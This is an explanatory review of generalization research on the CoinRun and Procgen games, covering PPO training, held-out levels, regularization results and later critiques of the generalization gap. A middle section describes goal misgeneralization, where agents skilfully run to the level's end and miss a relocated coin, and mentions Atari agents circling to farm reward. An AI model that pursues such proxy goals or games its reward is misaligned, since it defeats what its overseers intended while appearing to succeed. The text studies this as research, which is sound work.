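# Generalization studies on CoinRun and Procgen, and what changed when the same games were used to study goal misgeneralization

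## Learning to play generated levels, and two ways to fail on new ones

CoinRun is a simple platform game, and Procgen is a set of sixteen arcade-style games that includes CoinRun. Researchers at OpenAI built them in 2018 and 2019 to study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They wanted to measure how well a trained program plays levels it has never seen. In 2021 and 2022, another group of researchers altered a few of these games and found an unusual kind of failure, in which programs crossed unfamiliar levels skillfully but then went to the wrong place. This is called goal misgeneralization.

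### One level of CoinRun

A CoinRun level starts with a character at the far left and a single coin at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles, and hitting any of them kills the character immediately. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019), the only reward is a fixed positive amount for collecting the coin. An *episode* is one attempt at a level, which ends when the character collects the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

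The *agent* is the program that controls the character, in these experiments a neural network. At every time step it receives an *observation*, which in CoinRun is a color image of 64 by 64 pixels centered on the character. A still image doesn't show speed, so the designers painted two small squares into a corner of the image to encode it. The agent then chooses an *action*, such as jumping or moving right. The game advances by one step and returns a new image and a *reward*, which is zero except on the step when the character touches the coin. Training changes the agent's *policy*, the rule that assigns a probability to each action given the current image.

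The agent receives only pixels and a numerical reward, not the rules, so it has to learn any connection between the image of a coin and the reward from the episodes it plays. This matters later because, in the original game, touching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level are practically the same event.

### PPO, the actor and the critic

Most of the experiments train agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that also came from OpenAI. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, the algorithm uses the record of that play to adjust the network, and the cycle repeats.

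The network has two outputs. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses actions. The *critic* predicts how much reward is still to come, with later reward counting for less. In CoinRun, each step of delay multiplies the value of the coin by 0.999. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, so at the start the coin's value is between about 95% and 61% of its full reward. An accurate critic's prediction would therefore rise as the character nears the coin, and fall to almost zero when a fatal collision is unavoidable.

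The critic's predictions serve as a yardstick for the actor. If an action led to more reward than the critic had predicted, the algorithm makes that action more probable in similar situations, and if it led to less, less probable. The difference is called the advantage, written $\hat A_t$ for the action at step $t$. PPO's particular contribution is a limit on how hard any one batch of experience can push. With one symbol changed, the formula in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) for the quantity that PPO maximizes is

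$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a jump that turned out well had a probability of 0.10 under the old policy. $L$ increases as the new policy raises that probability to 0.12 and then stays flat, so the policy changes in small steps.

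After training, only the actor controls the character. Researchers can still read the critic's output, and some of the later experiments depend on doing so.

### A seed for every level

A level generator is a program that builds levels from random choices, a technique called procedural generation. In CoinRun, these choices include the number of sections in a level, the length and height of each section, and how often obstacles appear. A single number, the seed, determines all of the choices, so reusing a seed always produces the same level. Different seeds almost always produce different levels, and CoinRun has $2^{32}$ seeds, a little over four billion.

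For an experimenter this is very convenient. She can set aside 500 seeds for training, or 16,000, and test the agent on levels from other seeds. Those are *held-out levels*: the same generator made them, but the agent never trained on them. If she tests the agent on them without any further training, the test is *zero-shot*. The *generalization gap* is then

$$\text{gap} = \text{score on training levels} - \text{score on held-out levels}$$

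A large gap indicates *overfitting*, meaning the agent has learned things that hold only for its training levels. A small gap doesn't by itself show that the agent plays well, since an agent that dies on every level has no gap.

### What the Atari scores could not show

Before CoinRun and Procgen, researchers usually tested agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform with dozens of Atari 2600 games. They trained an agent on a game and reported its score on that same game. Without a separate set of test levels, they could not compare its performance on familiar and new levels. A high score could mean either that the agent had learned to play the game or that it had learned what to do in one particular sequence of situations.

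Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the platform was fully deterministic. Each game began in the same state, and the same actions always had the same results, so an agent could score highly by memorizing one good series of button presses. An algorithm called Brute does roughly that without looking at the screen, and at one point it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

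Machado and colleagues proposed *sticky actions* as a remedy. The game occasionally ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action, which breaks a memorized series of button presses. Sticky actions do much less against a neural network that has memorized levels, as *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) showed with small mazes. In each maze, the agent had to collect objects with positive reward and avoid objects with negative reward, and the best possible score was always 2.1. Each maze came from a seed, and training and testing used separate pools of seeds. On the simplest mazes, the best agents with convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) scored as follows.

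| Training mazes | Score on training mazes | Score on held-out mazes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Judged by training scores alone, these four agents looked equally good. Adding sticky actions to the training mazes barely helped tell them apart, because the networks could recover from a small push off course. Agents that failed on held-out mazes still scored well on the familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the sign of each object's reward was kept or flipped by a separate coin flip in every training maze, which left nothing general to learn. Agents trained on 10 or 100 of these mazes still reached a training score of 2.1, which they can only have done by memorizing.

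In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI later deliberately recreated the Atari situation by training agents on Procgen levels that always came in the same order. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. Tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

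### Changing the game as well as the level

Held-out levels differ from training levels only as much as two training levels differ from each other. A *shifted test* changes the generator or the game itself. Two other 2018 studies include shifted tests.

*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested agents on alternative game modes that the original designers had built for human players decades earlier. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and going up while avoiding the cars is a sound plan in every mode. An agent trained in the default mode scored 31.4 there, but 15.8 in a mode with identical graphics in which some cars speed up and slow down. Training from scratch in that variable-speed mode gave 29.9, about twice as high. The default-mode agent scored 0.2 in a mode with buses and faster, heavier traffic. That score is harder to interpret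 because the mode is difficult even for agents trained in it from scratch, which averaged only 4.8 after the same length of training.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) used both hand-made levels and level generators for four games. In its version of Zelda, the player has to fetch a key and leave through a door while enemies attack. An agent trained on one hand-made level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On six other sets of levels it never scored above 0.51, and on four of the six it did worse than random button-pressing. Training on generated levels helped a great deal with new levels from the same generator, but often much less with hand-made ones, so an agent can overfit to a generator as well as to a fixed set of levels. In Frogs, a game of crossing roads and rivers,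 the best agent won 57% of difficult generated levels and none of the hand-made ones.

Two remarks in this study are probably more interesting now than they were in 2018. Justesen and colleagues suspected that agents learned to find their way more easily in Frogs than in the other games because the goal is always at the top of the screen. They also noted that their best Zelda agents fought enemies reliably but only sometimes picked up the key and left through the door. The scores could not show whether the maze was too hard for these agents or whether they had, in the paper's words, "a lack of motivation towards the key and door."

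### Incompetence and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a name for the second possibility. The *intended goal* is whatever the reward function pays for, in CoinRun reaching the coin. A *proxy goal* is a different aim that would earn nearly the same reward in training, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call these the intended and the behavioral objective, and they separate two ways in which an agent can do badly in a changed environment:

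- In a *capability failure* the agent acts incompetently. It dies, gets stuck or wanders about.
- In *goal misgeneralization* it stays competent but acts as if it pursued a proxy goal.

The words "as if" are needed here because Langosco and colleagues write that the agent "appears to optimize a different reward", and it is also disputed whether the agent has anything that should be called a goal.

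If someone moves the coin in a CoinRun level to a ledge halfway along, one agent might run into an obstacle, while another gets past every obstacle, passes under the ledge and runs on to the far wall. Both score zero, so a researcher has to look at where the character went to tell the two failures apart.

Testing on held-out levels would not have revealed this failure either. The original generator puts the coin at the right-hand end for every seed, so an agent that simply heads right collects it as reliably on new levels as on training levels, and its generalization gap can be zero. To detect the failure, a researcher needs a *distinguishing level*, one on which pursuing the proxy goal reduces reward under the intended goal. Placing the coin at random produces many such levels, but not every level qualifies, because the agent sometimes picks up the coin on its way right.

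The CoinRun failure is different from a badly chosen reward. CoinRun's reward function matches exactly what its designers wanted, and the agent scores low on the shifted test. Machado and colleagues mention Atari games in which an agent can maximize its score by going in circles collecting small rewards, while ignoring what a human player would take to be the point. In those games the agent's score is high, and the fault is in the reward function.

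Goal misgeneralization also requires some success at the older problem of generalizing to new levels. An agent that has memorized ten levels will mostly die on an eleventh. Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions. The training levels must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it in the test. Games built to produce robust skills are therefore a natural place to look for wrong goals.

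The CoinRun paper came out as a preprint in December 2018, and Procgen followed in December 2019. The first preprint on the altered Procgen games appeared in May 2021 and used the term "objective robustness failure". The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022 used "goal misgeneralization" instead, a name Langosco and colleagues credit to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

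## CoinRun in 2018: how many levels an agent needs

Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun to find out how many levels an agent has to train on before it can play new ones. OpenAI had already tried something similar with the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, where agents trained on some levels and then practiced for a million time steps on the test levels. Without that practice, they did badly. CoinRun is a much simpler game with an almost endless supply of levels, and all its tests are zero-shot, meaning agents get no practice on the test levels.

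CoinRun was deliberately made simple. Given enough levels and enough training, the agents learned to play close to optimally on all kinds of CoinRun levels. A low test score therefore can't mean that the game is too hard for the algorithm, as it might in the Freeway mode with buses.

### What varies from level to level

The rules are the same on every level. The coin is the only reward, so an agent's score on a set of levels is the percentage on which it gets the coin.

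The generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, which affects several of its later choices. Cobbe and colleagues wanted this mix to serve as a curriculum, with easy levels preparing the agent for hard ones. The generator also varies how levels look, choosing at random from 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles, according to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) in *Network Randomization*.

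### Nine training sets

The main experiment uses nine agents that differ only in their training levels. Eight of them train on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and each episode uses a level drawn at random from the agent's set. The ninth has an unbounded set and sees a new level in almost every episode, about 2 million in all. Every agent trains for 256 million time steps. Cobbe and colleagues then evaluated each trained agent over 10,000 episodes for every data point. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets.

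Holding the number of steps constant means that agents with fewer levels see each one more often. At roughly 2 million episodes per agent, the agent with 100 levels plays each of them about 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels plays each about 125 times. (In OpenAI's announcement of the game, Cobbe and colleagues put the figure at "thousands to millions of times", which looks too high given their own numbers.)

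They ran the experiment with two networks. Nature-CNN is a small convolutional network with three layers, named after the journal in which its designers reported their Atari results in 2015. IMPALA-CNN is a deeper one from a 2018 training system called IMPALA. The appendix to the first version of the paper gives these percentages of levels solved:

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
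|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 30.5 | 99.4 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 36.6 | 99.2 | 54.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 39.4 | 97.7 | 66.4 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 43.3 | 97.8 | 78.7 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 50.6 | 97.7 | 87.2 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 61.2 | 98.1 | 93.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 70.3 | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 95.5 |

In the bottom row, the Nature-CNN agent does 13.7 points worse in the test than in training, even though it almost never sees the same level twice and so has nothing to memorize. This is because the test levels in this version were all of the highest difficulty, while the training levels covered all three difficulties. Part of every gap in the table therefore comes from harder levels and not from overfitting.

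The unbounded agent's test score is a fairer baseline because that agent faced the same hard levels. Nature-CNN scores 27 points below it with 4,000 training levels and 7 points below it with 16,000. IMPALA-CNN scores 8 points below it with 4,000 and 1 point below it with 16,000. In the published version, Cobbe and colleagues drew the test levels from the same mix as the training levels, which removed the mismatch. They concluded both times that overfitting is substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000.

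"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" concluded that good generalization takes far more training levels than earlier work on transfer in reinforcement learning had used. But the table doesn't support any single number of levels. IMPALA-CNN trained on 2,000 levels does slightly better on the test than Nature-CNN trained on unlimited levels. With only 100 levels, the two networks do equally badly, so a better network helped only when it had enough levels to learn from.

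Training scores predict test scores poorly. IMPALA-CNN agents solve between 97.7% and 99.4% of their training levels regardless of how many levels they train on, and the one with the highest training score has the lowest test score.

### Larger networks

Cobbe and colleagues also tried a larger IMPALA network, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer. (A residual block is a group of layers that adds its output to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train.) The larger network did even better. They expected much larger networks to have more capacity to generalize, as is common in supervised learning, where a network learns from labeled examples. Beyond this size, though, the gains shrank and training became much slower.

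Cobbe and colleagues trained each network on the unbounded set and measured how fast it learned, since every level there is new and an agent can improve only by generalizing. They also trained each network on a fixed set of 500 levels and tested it on new ones. The larger networks did better on both measures, but they preferred the fixed set because, for instance, a well-chosen learning rate might speed up learning on the unbounded set without much helping an agent that has only 500 levels.

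Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues also proposed the fixed set of 500 levels as a benchmark. An ordinary agent overfits badly on a set this small, which leaves room for a better method to show an improvement. Their released code lets other researchers train on the same 500 levels.

### Remedies for overfitting

Researchers who train networks to classify images have several standard ways to reduce overfitting, known together as regularization. These were much less common in reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this was because people tested their agents on the training levels, where there is no gap for regularization to close. They tried four of the standard methods on 500 levels with the IMPALA-CNN network:

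- An *L2 penalty* adds a cost to training in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. Of the coefficients they tried, up to 0.00025, the best was 0.0001.
- *Dropout* switches off a random selection of the network's units during training, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. They tried probabilities up to 0.25, and 0.1 worked best. Agents with dropout learned more slowly and got 512 million steps instead of 256 million.
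- *Data augmentation* alters the images that the agent sees. They used a variant of a method called cutout, which covers several rectangles of varying size with random colors.
- *Batch normalization* rescales the outputs of each convolutional layer using the average and spread of the current batch of images. In tests, a running average takes the place of the batch figures.

Two separate experiments also made the agent's behavior more random during training. In one, the game sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. The other raised PPO's *entropy bonus*, a term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. Both ran for 512 million steps.

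All of these changes improved test performance. The paper plots the improvements but doesn't tabulate them, and its text mostly ranks them. The L2 penalty reduced the generalization gap more than dropout did. Cobbe and colleagues call the improvements from data augmentation and batch normalization significant. Adding randomness helped more than any of these four changes, and the two ways of adding it helped about equally. The ranking is a bit rough because some agents trained twice as long as others.

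Randomness did best, which is somewhat surprising because sticky actions had done little against memorization in the mazes of Zhang and colleagues. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary a lot between games, and to be smaller in games that already contain a lot of chance. CoinRun contains very little, so the choice of games may explain the difference between the two studies, but neither study tests this.

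Combining data augmentation, batch normalization and the L2 penalty gave only slightly better test scores than the best of them alone, so Cobbe and colleagues thought the three methods might address similar causes of poor generalization. They had little success combining added randomness with the other methods and did not know why.

### What happened when others tried the remedies

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) did not reproduce the combined agent's small advantage in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*. They used the same code and the same 500 levels, and tested on new levels of the highest difficulty. Adding dropout to an agent with the L2 penalty and data augmentation lowered the test score, and adding batch normalization lowered it further, although the combination with batch normalization had been the best agent in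 the 2018 paper.

Their explanation starts from a difference between reinforcement learning and image classification. A classifier's training images stay the same whatever the network does, but an agent produces its own training data by playing. Dropout and batch normalization both add noise to the network's calculations. Igl and colleagues list three ways in which this noise can do harm:

1. It can lead to a bad action during play. In CoinRun that may kill the character, and the agent then learns nothing about the rest of the level.
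2. It makes the critic's predictions less steady, and PPO uses these predictions to judge the actor's choices.
3. It disturbs the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and the old probability of an action, because the noise may differ between the two calculations.

Igl and colleagues therefore switched the noise off while the agent played and in the critic, and kept it in only part of the calculation that updates the actor. With dropout, this made learning faster, but the agents still performed clearly worse than those without dropout. So noise in the wrong places can't be the whole explanation, at least for dropout. They suspect that dropout adds too little to what the L2 penalty and data augmentation already do, and they mention that batch normalization is known to interact badly with the L2 penalty. They got a better agent by applying the same idea to a different method, which limits how much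 information about the image the network can pass to the actor and critic.

Lee and colleagues asked whether the remedies also help when a level looks different. They trained agents on a single CoinRun level for 100 million steps and then changed only its background. This shifted test is very mild for a human player, since every obstacle stays where it was. With plain PPO, success fell from 100% to 34.6%. With the remedies, at the settings that worked best in 2018, success was 34.1% for the L2 penalty, 31.5% for batch normalization, 25.3% for dropout and 41.9% for cutout. These are averages over only three runs with a wide spread (12 points for dropout), so the low figure for dropout probably shouldn't count for much. But none of the four remedies came close to restoring success to 100%.

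Lee and colleagues' method reached 78.1%. It passes each image through an extra layer with random weights and keeps redrawing those weights during training, which changes colors and textures but keeps the layout recognizable. In a larger experiment, agents trained on 500 levels with half of the visual themes and then played 1,000 levels with the other half. The new method reached 58.7%, against 39.8% for cutout. Training on one level is an extreme case, but this larger experiment is close to the original benchmark, and success was still much lower on unfamiliar themes than on familiar ones.

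### CoinRun-Platforms and RandomMazes

Cobbe and colleagues built two more games and repeated the main experiment to test whether the overfitting was peculiar to CoinRun. Both games require memory, because the agent has to explore and should remember where it has been. The team therefore added an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one time step to the next, on top of IMPALA-CNN.

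In CoinRun-Platforms, levels are larger than in CoinRun, with moving monsters and several coins scattered randomly across platforms. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9. The episode ends when the agent collects every coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 steps. The game is much harder than CoinRun, and agents trained for 2 billion steps had still not finished learning. On an unbounded set of levels, training plateaued only after about 6 billion steps, at an average of 20 points per level.

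After 2 billion steps, an agent trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 training levels, the averages were 10.4 and 8.9, and with 6,400 they were 11.7 and 11.4. With the unbounded set, they were 16.0 and 15.9, nearly equal as expected, because the game has no difficulty settings that could create a mismatch between training and test levels.

As the number of levels grows, the training scores fall at first and then rise. In supervised learning, more training data usually makes the training score worse, because there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the range of levels in the larger sets, which they argue makes an agent more likely to learn skills that carry over from one training level to another.

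RandomMazes is visually much simpler. Each level is a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide, and the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around it. The episode ends when it reaches the goal or after 500 steps. As with CoinRun, the two versions of the paper use different test levels: only mazes more than 20 cells wide in the first, and mazes of all sizes in the published one. The training scores are identical in both versions, so these are almost certainly the same agents. The percentages of mazes solved were:

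| Training mazes | Training | Test, all sizes | Test, large mazes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 49.6 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 67.1 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 92.3 |
| 256,000 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Unbounded | 98.8 | 99.4 | 97.8 |

With 1,000 training mazes, the gap between training and test performance is 24 or 55 points, depending on which mazes are in the test. Overfitting is strong in both cases, and removing most of it takes about 64,000 mazes. Cobbe and colleagues thought the need for memory might be part of the difficulty, and wondered whether a different kind of memory network would generalize better. In OpenAI's announcement, they listed the relationship between a game's complexity and the number of levels it requires as a question for future research.

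### The place of the coin

Cobbe and colleagues state the coin's position at the far right as one of the rules of the game, and they neither vary it nor discuss it. A fixed position suited their question, which was whether an agent that can finish its training levels can also finish new ones. They make no claim about whether the agent is heading for the coin or for the end of the level, and their curves would look the same either way.

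CoinRun-Platforms is the one game in the paper where an agent that only ran to the right would leave coins behind, because the coins are scattered and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps to get them. But Cobbe and colleagues used the game to measure overfitting, and their agents trained on scattered coins from the beginning, so they never had a reason to treat the right-hand end as the goal.

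A more informative test would train an agent on ordinary CoinRun and then test it on levels where the coin is somewhere else. CoinRun-Platforms would have been a poor choice for this test because its levels are also larger, its monsters and scoring are different, and its images lack the painted squares that show how fast a CoinRun agent is moving. An agent that failed there might have been unable to handle those differences. In 2021, Langosco and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the coin's position in CoinRun.

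## Procgen in 2019: sixteen games and a standard score

Results on CoinRun and its two companion games could not show whether agents overfit as strongly in other kinds of games. Atari had dozens of different games but no supply of new levels. Procgen was meant to offer both variety and new levels, with sixteen games that each had their own level generator. CoinRun was the first of the sixteen. Cobbe and colleagues released Procgen with rules for training and testing, and with a formula that puts scores from all the games on one scale.

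### Sixteen games with one set of controls

In Maze, a mouse must find a piece of cheese in a maze of 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. In Heist, the player collects colored keys to open the locks in front of a gem. In Miner, the player digs for diamonds without getting crushed by boulders. StarPilot is a shooting game. Every game produces images the same size as CoinRun's and accepts the same fifteen actions, so researchers can train agents on all of them with the same program. Some of the actions do nothing in some games.

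Cobbe and colleagues gave the generators as much freedom as they could, and they believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable. They wanted the games to run at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core, and an ordinary PPO agent to make good progress within 200 million steps. By default, the games require little memory and no special exploration methods. Playing well depends mostly on recognizing the important objects in the image and reacting to them. The same actions on the same level always have the same result, so the variety comes from the levels.

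Procgen made one change to CoinRun, removing from the images the painted squares that showed the character's speed. This makes the game much harder. The coin stayed at the far right. Ninja, another platform game, has a similar layout, with a mushroom as the reward at the end of the level.

### Hard and easy settings

Each game has a hard and an easy setting with different mixes of levels, and the difficulty of individual levels varies a lot within both. For the hard setting, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels and train for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours per game on one GPU. For the easy setting, they recommend 200 training levels and 25 million steps, which takes about 3 hours. One run on each of the sixteen games takes roughly 384 GPU-hours in the hard setting and 48 in the easy one.

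To measure how quickly an agent learns in Procgen, researchers train and test it on the full range of levels. To measure generalization, they train it on the fixed set of 500 or 200 levels, then test it without further training on levels drawn from the full range, almost none of which it has seen.

### The normalized return

Rewards differ between games. A perfect player earns 10 points in CoinRun and 40 in BigFish, so an average of the raw scores would mostly reflect the games with large rewards. Cobbe and colleagues rescale the average reward $R$ in each game:

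$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

For CoinRun, $R_{\min}$ is 5 and $R_{\max}$ is 10. An agent that gets the coin on 80% of held-out levels has an average reward of 8, so its normalized return is $(8-5)/(10-5)=0.6$. An agent that gets the coin on half of the levels scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. The benchmark score is the mean normalized return over the sixteen games.

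The lower constant, $R_{\min}$, is meant to be a score that is trivial to reach. It comes from an agent trained with its images masked out. In CoinRun, where the coin is the only reward, $R_{\min}$ is 5, half of the available reward. This means the blind agent collects the coin on about half of the levels, presumably by running right and jumping.

Cobbe and colleagues set the upper constant in three ways. For eleven games, including CoinRun, they used the highest possible reward, which is obvious. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, they generated many levels and averaged the highest reward a player could earn on each. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion steps, forty times the normal training. A score of 1 in those two games therefore means matching that agent's score, which they judged to be very close to optimal.

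### Up to 10,000 levels

The main experiment repeats the CoinRun study on all sixteen games. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each. In almost every game, the agents overfit strongly to the small sets, and closing the generalization gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The recommended training set of 500 levels, the same number as in the CoinRun benchmark, is near the point where agents begin to generalize.

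In many of the games, agents also did better on their training levels once the training set grew past a certain size. The same thing had happened in CoinRun-Platforms, and Cobbe and colleagues explain it in much the same way, saying that what an agent learns on some levels of a varied set helps it on others. They now call this an *implicit curriculum*.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. In eight games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, they picked one very hard level and trained a PPO agent only on that level. A player pressing buttons at random would almost never reach a reward on these levels, so the agent had nothing to learn from. After 200 million steps, its average reward was 0 in all eight games. This shows that too little variety can stop an agent from learning even its training levels. But it is an extreme case with hand-picked levels, so it doesn't prove that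 larger sets help because they contain easier levels.

The experiment that imitated Atari by presenting levels in a fixed order used the easy setting. Each episode ended at the agent's first failure, and the agents rarely got past the twentieth level. They did so badly when the order was random that a rising training score can be misleading even in a game with a level generator.

### Larger networks, and better ones

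Cobbe and colleagues compared the small Nature-CNN and three sizes of IMPALA-CNN, with the normal number of channels, twice as many and four times as many. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the number of weights. As in CoinRun, the larger networks learned faster and generalized better, although the gains were much larger in some games than in others. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train, whereas in the original CoinRun it had solved about 90% of its training levels.

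They also tried Rainbow, a deep Q-learning algorithm that learns to predict the value of each action and picks the one with the highest prediction. It did much better than PPO in several games and badly in others, and they could not explain why it was so unstable.

Researchers were still improving the network several years later. After processing an image, IMPALA-CNN lists every feature at every position and passes this list to a layer that holds 84% of its weights. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impoola* that a programming mistake once shrank this layer to a tiny fraction of its size, and the agent still played well. They then replaced the list with the average of each feature over the whole image. In a network with twice the normal number of channels, this cuts the number of weights from 1.44 million to 0.41 million.

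On held-out levels in the easy setting, their largest network scored 17% higher than IMPALA-CNN and had 35% fewer weights. When the two designs were compared at double width, IMPALA-CNN did nearly as well on the training levels, so most of the improvement was in generalization. In the hard setting, the new design was better on both training and held-out levels.

Averaging discards information about where things are in the image. When Trumpp and colleagues shifted the fish in BigFish images by a few pixels, the old network's actions changed much more than the new one's. The new design helped most in games where the image isn't centered on the character. In the easy versions of CoinRun and Ninja, where it is centered, the old network did better, especially early in training, but it lost this advantage in the hard setting. An average score across sixteen games can hide the fact that a change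 helps in some games and hurts in others.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the original ones. Trumpp and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the scores to reduce the effect of extreme results. For the hard setting, they used 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps. They attribute these figures to the Procgen paper, but it gives 500 levels and 200 million steps.

Two other recent papers use Procgen for different purposes. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recordings of play to predict the next image and reward, then trained agents inside its predictions instead of in the real games. They report much better generalization than earlier methods on held-out levels of seven Procgen games. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues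 (2026) return to the instability of deep Q-learning. One cause they propose is a feedback loop in which a reward also raises the predicted value of an action in similar situations, which then raises the original prediction further. They tested their remedies on Atari and Procgen and report competitive results. The two papers' scores can't be ranked together because their training data and training time differ too much.

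### What does the gap measure?

A normalized return measures how much reward an agent earns on new levels from the same generator. It is a reasonable way to compare training methods, and using sixteen games makes it harder for a method to score well just because it suits one of them. The score doesn't show why an agent fails on a level, or what the agent is heading for when it succeeds.

The generalization gap is harder to interpret. Cobbe and colleagues noted that in some games it was small only because the agents played badly on both sets of levels. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting the gap alongside the test score, never instead of it. It adds that someone choosing a method for a new task might accept a slightly lower test score for a smaller gap, because the method is less likely to do much worse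 in use than in training.

In September 2026, Keshari, an independent researcher, took this criticism further in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* Keshari argues that a gap means little unless we know how well a player pressing buttons at random would do on the same levels. Keshari calls this score the *random floor*, and it takes only minutes to measure.

Keshari also examined how agents choose their actions during a test. An agent can *sample*, drawing an action at random according to the actor's probabilities, or be *greedy*, always taking the most probable action. If the actor gives one action nearly all the probability, the two methods produce much the same play. Otherwise, the same network can play very differently depending on the method.

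The experiment covers eight games in the easy setting. For each game, Keshari trained six PPO agents, three for each of two network designs, on 200 levels for 8 million steps, then tested every agent both ways on the same held-out levels. The table shows average rewards before normalization. The last column gives the gap when actions are sampled.

| Game | Random player, held-out | Sampled, held-out | Greedy, held-out | Gap, sampled |
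|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

Miner and Heist have almost the same gap between scores on training levels and scores on new levels. On new levels, the Miner agents score about five times as much as a random player, so they still play well, though somewhat worse than in training. The Heist agents do no better than a random player on new levels, so there is no sign that anything they learned carries over.

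These agents have practically no generalization gap in CoinRun, but they get the coin on only 57% of held-out levels. The blind agent used to set $R_{\min}$ gets it on about 50%, and the random player gets it on 33%, for a normalized return of −0.34. Trumpp and colleagues describe the zero of the scale as the score of a random agent, but in CoinRun it is the blind agent's score, which is clearly higher. Keshari acknowledges that the blind agent would be a stricter comparison than the random player.

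With sampled actions, scores were significantly above the random floor in five of the eight games (StarPilot, FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball) after correcting for testing eight games. For BigFish and BossFight, six agents were too few to tell. Scores on Heist were not distinguishable from the floor, but a separate test did not establish that they were equal to it.

In Miner and Heist, the agents did significantly worse than random play when they acted greedily, always taking the most probable action. Keshari suggests that a greedy agent with no strong preference can get stuck repeating a failed move, whereas a random player eventually tries something else.

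Another possible reason is that several buttons can do the same thing. In Miner, three actions move the player left. If each has a probability of 0.15 and some other move has 0.25, the total probability of moving left is 0.45, but the greedy rule picks the other move. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The results did not improve in Miner, Heist or CoinRun, so equivalent buttons are probably not the main reason. The test is rough because some actions are equivalent only in certain situations.

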